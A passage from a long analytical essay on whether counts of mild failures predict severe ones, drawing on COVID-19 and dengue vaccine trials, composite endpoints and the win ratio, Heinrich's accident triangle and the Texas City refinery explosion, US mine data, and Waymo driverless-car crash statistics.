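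Moderna had much stronger evidence. All 30 severe cases in its trial were in the placebo group, which puts efficacy against severe disease above about 87% by a standard exact calculation. This count excludes one possible severe case in the vaccine group. A participant over 65 was hospitalized two months after the second dose with an oxygen saturation of 88%. An outside laboratory had found the virus, but the hospital swab was negative, so the investigators did not count the case. Including it would lower the bound to about 80%.

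However, even the severe endpoint included people who were not very ill. Of Moderna's 30 severe cases, 21 met the definition only because of a low oxygen reading. Nine people went to hospital and one died, so the trial's evidence on deaths came from a single case. Pfizer's one severe case in the vaccine group had a reading of 93% and no risk factors, and received no further medical care. Doshi (2020) had warned about this in slides for the FDA's advisers, noting that about one in 20 healthy people over 65 have a reading of 92% or lower.

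### The objection and the replies

Peter Doshi, an editor at the *BMJ*, made the broader objection before either company had results. In *Will covid-19 vaccines save lives?* (2020), he pointed out that none of the trials under way could detect a reduction in hospital admissions, intensive care or deaths. US data from April 2020 suggested that 3.4% of people with symptoms went to hospital. At that rate, the 150 to 160 cases the companies planned for their final analyses would include about five admissions.

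Doshi also worried about who was in the trials. Frail elderly people account for a disproportionate share of deaths, so a vaccine that worked only in healthy adults could cut cases substantially but save few lives. This is a better argument than the one about sample size alone, because recruiting more healthy volunteers would not fix the problem.

Several of the FDA's advisers shared these concerns when they met on 22 October. Luigi Notarangelo of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases called the efficacy measures "skewed towards mild disease" (Overley, 2020, *FDA Advisers Fear Coronavirus Vaccines Won't Help Enough*). The committee still broadly endorsed the agency's approach. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes 161st Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2020), officials stressed that companies should keep following volunteers after a vaccine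 had met its primary endpoint, to evaluate protection against severe disease.

Tal Zaks, Moderna's chief medical officer, replied to Doshi that if an endpoint is a fifth or a tenth as common, the trial has to be five or ten times larger or longer. A trial of 300,000 people would cost ten times as much as one that already costs $500 million to $1 billion, and too many people would die waiting for the results. Philip Krause, a senior FDA vaccine official, also estimated that a trial counting severe disease might need to be almost ten times as big. In Moderna's trial, 16% of placebo cases were severe by the company's definition, which suggests a factor of about six. Hospital admissions were 3.4% of cases, which suggests a factor closer to 30.

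The regulators also relied on experience with other vaccines. Krause told the meeting that no known vaccine worked against mild disease without working better against severe disease. His colleague Doran Fink was more cautious, saying in a remark quoted in Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines* that there were "multiple examples" of vaccines with this pattern. Zaks cited influenza vaccines, but Doshi answered that nobody had run a randomised trial large enough to show whether those vaccines prevent deaths in elderly people living at home. The FDA's guidance advises companies to consider making their trials large enough to formally test protection against severe disease, because a vaccine might protect against it much better than against mild disease.

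Longer follow-up supported the regulators. *Efficacy of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine at Completion of Blinded Phase* reports Moderna's results after a median of 5.3 months, with 55 symptomatic cases on the vaccine and 744 on placebo, an efficacy of 93.2%. For severe disease, *A Comprehensive Review on the Current Vaccines and Their Efficacies* reports 2 cases on the vaccine and 106 on placebo, an efficacy of 98.2%. If vaccinated people who caught Covid-19 had become severely ill as often as people on placebo who caught it, about eight of the 55 would have had severe disease, rather than two.

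### Protection after Omicron

After the Omicron variant spread in late 2021, vaccine protection fell much further against symptomatic infection than against severe illness. In England, Andrews and colleagues (2022) estimated that two doses of the Pfizer vaccine were 65.5% effective against symptomatic Omicron after two to four weeks, and 8.8% effective after 25 weeks or more. In Qatar, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2022) estimated that two Pfizer doses were 46.6% effective against symptomatic infection with the first Omicron subvariant for three months, then about 10% or less. Two doses remained 70% to 80% effective against hospital admission and death, and a booster raised this above 90%.

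In 2022, two vaccine doses given months earlier still prevented about three-quarters of the worst outcomes, but they would have looked nearly worthless if judged by symptomatic infection. A plausible explanation from immunologists is that antibodies that block infection fade and recognise a changed virus poorly, while immune memory responds too late to prevent mild illness but early enough to limit lung damage.

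These studies were observational, so differences in behaviour and past infection may have affected the estimates. Hospital counts also include some patients admitted for other reasons who happened to test positive, which usually makes protection against severe disease look weaker than it is. Neither problem is likely to explain so wide a gap. The mild endpoint had tracked the severe one closely against the 2020 virus, but it greatly understated protection against severe disease when the virus changed.

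### Dengvaxia

Dengvaxia, Sanofi's dengue vaccine, is close to the counterexample that Krause said didn't exist. Dengue has four types, and a second infection with a different type is often worse than the first, partly because antibodies from the first can help the new virus enter cells. In someone who has never had dengue, a vaccine may act like a silent first infection, so that their first real infection behaves like a second one.

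Sanofi tested its dengue vaccine in two trials, one with 10,275 children aged 2 to 14 in Asia and the other with 20,869 children aged 9 to 16 in Latin America. The primary endpoint in both was confirmed symptomatic dengue of any severity. Efficacy was 56.5% in Asia (Capeding et al., 2014) and 60.8% in Latin America (Villar et al., 2015). Efficacy against hospital admission for dengue looked higher at first. Over 25 months in Latin America, 17 vaccinated children were admitted, compared with 43 in a control group half the size, an efficacy of 80.3%.

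Hadinegoro and colleagues (2015) reported that in the third year of the Asian trial, 15 vaccinated children aged 2 to 5 went to hospital with dengue, compared with one child of that age in the control group, which was half as large. Regulators generally licensed the vaccine only for people aged nine and over. Age was a surrogate for past infection, since older children in these countries were more likely to have had dengue already.

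The trials took blood before vaccination from only a minority of the children, so researchers could not directly compare children with and without past infection across the full trials. Sridhar and colleagues (2018) inferred who had been infected before vaccination by using a newer antibody test on blood taken later. They estimated the share of children aged 2 to 16 who were hospitalized with dengue over five years.

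| | Vaccinated | Control | Difference per 1,000 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never infected before | 3.06% | 1.87% | 12 more |
| Infected before | 0.75% | 2.47% | 17 fewer |

The vaccine raised the admission rate by 75% in children with no earlier infection (95% confidence interval 14% to 170%) and cut it by 68% in children who had been infected before. Severe dengue also rose in the first group and fell in the second. The evidence of harm was less certain for previously uninfected children aged 9 to 16, where the estimated increase was 41% and the confidence interval included zero. At the rates in the table, vaccinating everyone would reduce total admissions only where more than about 41% of children had already had dengue.

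Sanofi announced the problem in November 2017. By then the Philippines had vaccinated more than 800,000 schoolchildren without testing them for past infection, and it suspended the programme within days. The World Health Organization later recommended testing people before vaccination where possible.

A more severe primary endpoint alone would not have prevented this, because it would have made Dengvaxia look safer over the first two years. Sanofi also needed several more years of follow-up. It needed blood samples from every child too, because an average, even of severe outcomes, can hide a group for whom the intervention is dangerous.

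### Composite endpoints

"Covid-19 of any severity" is in effect a composite endpoint, since it counts a cough and a death as one event each. Researchers combine outcomes to get more events, which allows a smaller trial, and to run one statistical test instead of many. This works well if the treatment affects every component about equally.

When a treatment affects mild and severe events differently, the most frequent component largely determines the composite result. The relative change in a composite is roughly the average of the changes in its components, weighted by how common each one is without treatment. If 95 of every 100 events without treatment are mild and five are severe, a treatment that cuts mild events by 30% and raises severe ones by 50% leaves 66.5 mild and 7.5 severe events. The total falls by 26%, from 100 to 74, despite the increase in severe events.

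The DREAM trial, published in 2006, had a similar imbalance. Its investigators gave rosiglitazone or a placebo to 5,269 people whose blood sugar was high but below the threshold for diabetes, and counted how many developed diabetes or died. This combined outcome occurred in 11.6% of people on the drug and 26.0% of those on placebo. Almost all the difference was in diagnoses of diabetes. Deaths were nearly equal, at 30 on the drug and 33 on placebo. Heart failure, which was not part of the combined outcome, affected 14 people on the drug and two on placebo.

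Ferreira-González and colleagues (2007) reviewed 114 heart trials with composite endpoints and found that treatment effects often differed between mild and severe outcomes. Treatments reduced the components that matter least to patients by 33%, but deaths by only 8%. Investigators are less likely to mislead readers if they report each component separately, though there are often too few severe events to interpret.

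### The win ratio

Pocock and colleagues (2012) proposed the win ratio so that the worst outcomes would take priority. Investigators compare every treated patient with every control patient, starting with the most serious outcome. If only one patient in the pair died, or one died earlier, the other wins. If death doesn't decide the comparison, they compare hospital admissions, then milder outcomes, and record a tie if none of these decides it. The win ratio is the treated patients' wins divided by their losses, so a value above 1 favours the treatment.

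A hypothetical trial has five patients in each group. In the control group, four have a mild illness and one stays well. In the treated group, one dies, one goes to hospital, one has a mild illness and two stay well. The table compares each treated patient with all five controls.

| Treated patient | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Went to hospital | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Had a mild illness | 0 | 1 | 4 |
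| Stayed well | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stayed well | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 6 |

A composite of any illness or death favours the treatment, with three events in the treatment group and four in the control group. But the win ratio is 8/11, or 0.73, which favours the control group.

But the method counts only which patient in a pair had the worse outcome, not how much worse it was. A pair in which one patient died and the other had a cough counts the same as a pair in which one had a cough and the other stayed well. Suppose the treated patient who went to hospital had stayed well instead. The treatment would then have 12 wins, 6 losses and 7 ties, a win ratio of 2 in its favour, even though the only death in the trial was in the treated group.

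The ratio also leaves out ties, so it can be large even when very few pairs differ. It depends on the length of the trial too, because deaths decide more pairs when follow-up is longer. The method is most useful when severe outcomes are common. In a 2018 trial of tafamidis, a drug for a heart disease caused by misfolded protein, about 30% of treated patients and 43% of those on placebo died within 30 months. Deaths therefore decided many pairs, and the win ratio of 1.70 reflected a real difference in survival.

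### Desirability of outcome ranking

Evans and colleagues (2015) developed a related method, desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR), for trials of antibiotics. Researchers first agree on a ranking of patients' overall results, from cured without complications, to cured with one complication, and so on down to death. They then estimate the probability that a randomly chosen treated patient does better than a randomly chosen control, counting each tie as half. A value of 50% means no difference. In the invented trial above, DOOR is 44%, and it rises to 62% if the patient in hospital stays well instead. Keeping the ties makes the size of the difference clearer, but DOOR still doesn't account for how much worse one rank is than the next.

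Evans and colleagues also suggested breaking ties in favour of the patient who took antibiotics for fewer days. Phillips, Morris and Walker objected that this could make an inferior treatment look superior. Suppose a long course cures 90% of patients and a short one cures 80%, and each patient on the short course is compared with each patient on the long one. Only the short-course patient recovers in 8% of these pairs. In another 74%, both recover or neither does, and the tie-break favours the short course. The short course therefore has a DOOR probability of 82%, although it cures fewer people.

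Ranking helps little when severe failures are very rare, as with the invented models A and B. B had fewer mild failures than A but five times as many severe ones. If an evaluator compares a random response from each model, about 97.5% of the pairs are ties. Nearly all the other pairs involve only a mild failure, so B wins about four times as many of them as A does. The win ratio therefore favours B almost as strongly as the plain violation rate does.

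Evans and Follmann (2016) proposed scoring each rank from 0 to 100, which lets researchers state how much worse one outcome is than another. Scoring A and B this way again requires a severity weight. If a harmless response scores 100, a mild failure 99 and a severe one 0, a severe failure counts 100 times as much as a mild one. That weight is well below the 375 at which A becomes the safer model.

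## Industrial accidents: whether minor injuries predict deaths

Safety managers in factories, mines and refineries also count mild events to judge the risk of severe ones. They usually track recordable injuries, which range from a cut that needs stitches to a lost arm, although they worry most about deaths and permanent disabilities. Much of their confidence in this measure goes back to *Industrial Accident Prevention*, a 1931 book by Herbert Heinrich, an official at the Travelers Insurance Company.

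Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers often draw these numbers as a triangle. He also argued that no-injury accidents and major injuries usually have the same main causes, so the many minor cases are the best evidence of what causes the rare major ones. Many safety professionals went further and concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in the same proportion.

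### Heinrich's data

Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's records are missing. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes a failed search for them. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. The size of the study is also unclear. Heinrich's 1959 edition mentions more than 5,000 cases, while *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) puts the number at about 50,000. If 5,000 cases fitted the ratio, more than 4,500 would be accidents in which nobody was hurt, and companies rarely kept files on those. Heinrich complained in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* that engineers were "seriously handicapped" by the lack of statistics on causes.

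Heinrich also changed his account of what the ratio covered. In 1931 he said all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second edition he described them as "of the same kind", and in the third he added that they involved the same person. Manuele points out that this gives strange results for some kinds of accident. By Heinrich's ratio, a construction worker who falls from the tenth floor has a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

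The biggest problem is that Heinrich defined a major injury as any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation official. He wrote that most of these were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments. So even if the ratio was accurate, it compared first-aid cases with insurance claims and did not predict how many workers would die.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a tower that separates liquid hydrocarbons. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how they pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid poured into the pressure-relief system and shot out of a stack open to the air. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion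 killed 15 contractors, all in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the equipment, and injured 180 people.

In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. Six days before the explosion, the site's leader told supervisors that safety performance in early 2005 "may be the best ever".

Other figures were getting worse. Accidental releases from tanks, pipes and other equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In March 2004 a pipe ruptured and started a fire that caused $30 million in damage, and three workers died in two other accidents that year. BP's injury rate counted each death as one injury, so the deaths barely affected it, and managers raised the site's bonuses anyway. BP's refining executives considered intervening further at Texas City, but the company's head of refinery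 safety said they held back because injury rates had improved.

An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found serious process-safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" its improving injury rates as evidence that process safety was acceptable. The Chemical Safety Board agreed, and also criticised the federal workplace regulator for focusing inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes.

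The injury figures may also have been incomplete. The refinery's 2005 safety plan warned that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". An injury rate can therefore fall because fewer people are getting hurt or because fewer injuries are being reported.

### Different hazards, different barriers

Handrails, good boots and tidy floors prevent slips, but preventing an explosion takes accurate gauges, regular pipe inspections and a relief system that burns off escaping vapour safely. BP's "Golden Rules of Safety" mostly covered personal risks such as working at heights, lifting loads and entering confined spaces. Workers could have followed all those rules without repairing the tower's gauge.

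Efforts to prevent minor injuries and major accidents also compete for money and attention. Late in 2004, BP's refining leadership asked the site to cut its budget by 25%, and the site's leader got less than half of the cut reversed. Shortly before the explosion, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and were told that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. Injuries counted against managers immediately, but equipment they neglected might not fail until after they had left the job.

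An invented refinery shows how this affects the numbers. It has 300 minor injuries and one expected death per decade.

| | Minor injuries | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Slips, cuts and strains | 290 | 0.10 |
| Fires, explosions and toxic releases | 10 | 0.90 |
| Total | 300 | 1.00 |
| Total after halving slips, cuts and strains | 155 | 0.95 |
| Total after halving fires, explosions and releases | 295 | 0.55 |

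Halving the slips, cuts and strains reduces minor injuries by 48% and deaths by 5%. Halving the fires, explosions and releases reduces minor injuries by less than 2% but deaths by 45%. Managers paid according to the injury rate will prefer the first programme, even though the second saves nine times as many lives.

Slips and explosions can still share some causes. The consultants at Texas City thought that when managers tolerated serious hazards, workers took more personal risks. If that is common, badly run sites will tend to have more of every kind of accident, and minor injuries will help to identify them. But a campaign about boots and handrails could lower the injury rate without improving how the site is run.

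### Evidence from US mines

Texas City is only one site, and investigators studied it because it exploded. To find out whether minor injuries predict deaths, researchers need to follow many sites, including those where nobody dies. Yorio and Moore, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, did this with government records on 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. They tested whether each type of incident predicted a death at the same mine the following year.

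The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means each additional incident raises the odds of a fatal year by 10%. The adjusted figures account for hours worked and the other types of incident.

| Incident in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 (1.05 to 1.82) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02) |
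| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (0.98 to 1.04) |
| Reportable incident with no injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 (1.01 to 1.03) |

Before adjustment, every type of incident predicted deaths. Much of this association was due to mine size, since mines with more workers have more injuries and more deaths. Mines that went on to have a fatal year had averaged ten times as many lost-time injuries as other mines, but only about twice as many per hour worked. After adjustment, ordinary injuries no longer had a statistically significant association with later deaths.

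Ordinary injuries may still help predict deaths. The two types of ordinary injury tend to occur at the same mines, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Each odds ratio also applies to only one extra injury. At 1.02, the top of the interval for lost-time injuries, 20 extra injuries would raise the odds of a fatal year by nearly 50%.

Incidents in which nobody was hurt remained significant. Mines that later had a death had reported these at almost seven times the hourly rate of other mines, a much bigger gap than for lost-time injuries. About 75% were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, which can easily kill anyone underneath. Yorio and Moore suggest that these incidents have more causes in common with fatal accidents, though they call the idea speculative. The gap may instead reflect differences between underground and open-pit mines. Almost half the mines in the study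 produced sand and gravel, usually from open pits with no roof to fall, and the analysis did not adjust for the type of mine.

Yorio and Moore also grouped mines by total working days lost or restricted because of injury. After adjustment for hours worked, mines with more than 100 such days had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the next year as mines with none. Mines with 1 to 16 days were no different from those with none. This suggests that more serious injuries are better predictors, but Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying several others, so the cut-offs need testing on new data.

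They concluded that reducing lesser incidents should reduce deaths by an unknown proportion. But their study supports only an association at the level of individual mines, because it did not test whether mines that cut their minor injuries later have fewer deaths. A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also supports using the triangle at individual mines, with "significant nuances and caveats". It adds little independent evidence, because it relies on the same government databases.

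Studies also disagree about whether minor and severe accidents have similar causes. Yorio and Moore cite one by Saloniemi and Oksanen that found different causes, and one by Wright and van der Schaaf, on British railways, that found similar ones. Both could be right, because the answer may depend on the industry and on how finely researchers divide the causes.

### When minor injuries fall faster than severe ones

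US insurance data suggest that minor work injuries can decline much more than serious ones. Manuele cites figures from the National Council on Compensation Insurance, which collects data on claims for these injuries. The frequency of claims fell by 54.7% from 1991 to 2008. Between 1999 and 2003, claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell by about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 by only about a fifth as much.

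Small and large claims both declined, but a company that assumed they had declined equally would have greatly overestimated its progress on serious injuries. Claim cost is an imperfect measure of severity because rising medical prices can push the same injury into a higher cost band. The figures also do not count deaths separately.

Injuries and deaths diverge more sharply in national statistics. ISHN, a workplace safety trade magazine, reports that sceptics of Heinrich's triangle cite data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics against it. The bureau's later figures support the sceptics. Between 2013 and 2023, recordable injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.3 to 2.4 per 100 full-time workers, while fatal injuries across all jobs rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.5 per 100,000 full-time workers.

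These totals combine very different jobs, and transport accidents cause more than a third of the deaths, so making factories safer would leave many of them unaffected. Employers can also under-report a sprain much more easily than a death. National figures therefore can't show what would happen at one site that reduced its minor injuries, but they do show that a country's recorded injuries can fall a lot over a decade while its death rate does not.

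### Process-safety indicators

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board urged companies to track process safety directly, using two types of indicator. Lagging indicators count past failures, such as leaks and near misses. Leading indicators measure whether staff are doing protective work, such as inspecting equipment on time and fixing the problems that earlier investigations found.

In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard with four tiers of indicator. The top two cover releases of hazardous material, divided by severity. The third covers events that test safety systems, such as a relief valve opening, and the fourth covers maintenance, training and other routine work. The standard keeps Heinrich's triangle but limits it to events that could lead to a fire, explosion or toxic release.

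Indicators like these would have given a better warning at Texas City. The increase in releases from 399 to 607 was far too large to be due to chance. The refinery completed 95% of its process-safety tasks in 2002 but 79% in 2004, after BP stopped using the completion rate to calculate bonuses. In the five years before the explosion, operators had filled the same tower above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. The stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents, only two of which BP had investigated as safety incidents.

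However, warning signs are easy to find once we know which refinery exploded. The Baker panel found process-safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, but only one had a disaster on this scale in 2005. A proper test would follow many refineries for years and check whether those with worsening indicators had more major accidents. Little public evidence of this kind exists, so the case for these indicators rests mainly on their closer causal connection to explosions.

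They also have practical limits. Serious releases are rare at any one plant. If a plant has two one year and five the next, a difference at least that large would occur nearly half the time even if the underlying risk had not changed. Records of routine tasks provide much more data but are easier to fake. At Texas City, staff checked off critical steps in the startup procedure without completing them, so a count of completed checklists would have looked reassuring.

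### Precursors of serious injury

Many companies now also look for precursors, events that could easily have killed or permanently disabled someone, whatever harm they did. A steel beam that swings past a worker's head is a precursor, but a sprained ankle on the stairs usually isn't, even though only the sprain counts toward the injury rate. Manuele accepts that frequent accidents involving a high-energy source, such as a moving vehicle or live electrical equipment, may predict severe ones.

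The roof falls in Yorio and Moore's study are the best evidence here that precursors can predict deaths, although the difference between underground and surface mines may explain part of the result. Counting precursors also requires judgement about what might have happened. Two assessors may disagree about how close an incident came to killing someone, and a manager whose bonus depends on the count has a reason to choose the milder assessment.

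Some fatal accidents may have no useful precursors on record. In Manuele's experience, many serious injuries come from unusual combinations of causes, with few similar incidents in a company's files. To prevent these injuries, engineers have to examine in advance how the equipment and the work could fail.

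## Driverless cars: minor and serious crashes counted over the same miles

Driverless taxis are AI systems that produce records of both mild and severe failures in ordinary use. Since 2021, US operators have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Until June 2025 they had to report any contact that damaged property, however slightly, so the reports range from scraped bumpers to serious injuries. One operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars travel without a human driver, so researchers can calculate its rates of minor and serious crashes over the same miles and compare both with human driving.

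### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. By the rule of three, the number of miles *n* that the cars must drive without a death, to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, is

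*n* ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years.

That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the rate to within 20%, and to show that it is lower than the human rate *H*. If the cars' true rate λ is 20% below *H*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes

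*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ))² ≈ 11 billion miles

The same calculations for more frequent events give much smaller numbers.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Event-free miles needed to match that rate | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
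| Miles needed to detect a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since driven almost exactly the minimum distance needed for such a proof, but it did so after opening its service to the public.

### Waymo's results by severity

Waymo's safety data page compares 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving on surface streets in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. We calculated the approximate counts below from the percentage reductions and numbers of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. We calculated the intervals from those counts, treating the human rate as exactly known.

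| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported crash | No longer compared | No longer compared | None given |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Death | Not published separately | Not published separately | None given |

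The reduction is larger for serious crashes. If they had fallen by only 82%, Waymo would have been expected to have about ten, and it would have had three or fewer by chance less than 1% of the time. But the count could be too low, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. If seven serious crashes were missing from the count, the reduction would be only about 82%.

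Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of them are never reported to police. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. Without the correction, human drivers would have had about 700 injury crashes, and Waymo's reductions would rise with severity, from 74% for any injury to 82% for airbag deployments and 95% for serious injuries.

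Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths. This is supported by figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US motor insurers fund. Human drivers in four of Waymo's areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on similar roads. This is higher than RAND's rate partly because a collision between two cars counts once for each car. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. To show a statistically significant improvement, Waymo would need to have been in no more than one. Even if its true rate were 80% lower than the human rate, it would have only about a two-in-three chance of having that few.

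The company has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about existing kinds of fatal crash, but they can't reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

### Why minor crashes are hard to compare

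The mildest crashes are the most frequent, but they give the least reliable comparison with human drivers. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Few drivers would call the police about a bump like that, and NHTSA estimates that at least 60% of crashes that only damage property go unreported.

Waymo (2025) announced in September that it would stop comparing its rate of all reported crashes with human drivers', which it called the "least trustworthy" comparison available. A change in federal rules that June had made the comparison less reliable. Operators no longer have to report damage below $1,000 unless the crash involved a single vehicle or the driverless car struck something. The count of minor crashes therefore depends on which vehicle struck the other, and human crash records have no equivalent rule.

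Waymo had already removed police-reported crashes from its main page, though it left the results in a file for researchers. It had a good reason, since California police records miss many damage-only collisions, but the page no longer showed the crash category in which Waymo's advantage had looked smallest. After 7.1 million miles, Waymo's own researchers had found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers, and 80% fewer crashes with injuries.

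To address the reporting problem, Teoh and colleagues read reports of 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies' cars, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. As a check, they looked for signs that police had been involved, and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, whose driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles.

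| Worst injury in the crash | Waymo crashes | Reduction compared with human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 63% (51% to 73%) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% (68% to 89%) |
| Unknown | 7 | 28% (−50% to 66%) |
| Death | 0 | Too few to estimate |
| All crashes | 64 | 68% (60% to 75%) |

Here too the reduction is larger for injuries than for damage alone. But if all the unknown cases involved injuries, the reduction for injury crashes would be about 75%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The absence of deaths is weak evidence, because human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over that distance.

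### Roads, fault and empty cars

Crash rates vary a lot between neighbourhoods, so Waymo's measured safety benefit depends on the area used for the human comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, which it weights towards the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found a human rate of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this difference. If we apply the same correction to the lower rate, Waymo's current reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco falls from 90% to about 64%.

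Waymo's comparison is probably more accurate, since dense districts have more crashes, but the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Neither analysis adjusts for the time of day. Crashes on slower roads also tend to be less severe, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

Both analyses count crashes regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, but the interval for that figure includes zero.

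The mix of crash types may help explain why mild and severe crashes fell by different amounts. In Waymo's latest data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower than expected (15 instead of 404), but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% lower (88 instead of 169). Injury crashes of all types except front-to-rear were 89% lower. A careful driver can do little about someone who fails to stop behind them. These collisions usually cause less serious injuries than those at intersections, so a count of mild crashes partly measures how other people drive.

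Driverless cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) is an independent analysis of all operators' crash reports. Among the crashes it compared, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only occupied cars were counted, so empty cars accounted for an estimated 42% of the gap.

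Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a strong argument that empty cars are not the main reason for its low crash rates, though they could still explain part of the reduction in injuries.

### Data from the company being judged

Jang and Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used their own methods, but both studies relied on crash reports written by the operators, and Teoh's also used Waymo's mileage figures. NHTSA can investigate suspicious reporting and has had reason to do so. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise did not fully report the crash and later agreed to a settlement with NHTSA.

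Even accurate reports can describe events misleadingly. Jang used an AI model to classify crashes from the operators' written descriptions alone. Separate data on the point of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these. Of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, 18 had descriptions that didn't mention it.

Insurance claims offer a partial check because they come from people seeking compensation. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million miles, in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and injury claims were 92% lower. The study counted claims against the car's side, so it leaves out many crashes that other drivers caused. These two reductions are much closer together than the mild and severe reductions in police-reportable crashes, which fits the explanation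 about other people's driving. However, Waymo employees helped write the study.

Jang describes a less favourable 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated group was less likely to crash in most conditions, but five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. That group included driver-assistance vehicles, which have human drivers, so the results may not apply to driverless taxis.

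### One company, one comparison

In Waymo's record, minor and serious crashes both fell when its software replaced human drivers. As with a single drug trial, one comparison can't show whether a drop in minor crashes predicts a drop in serious ones. Testing that would require results from several driving systems, or from several versions of one system.

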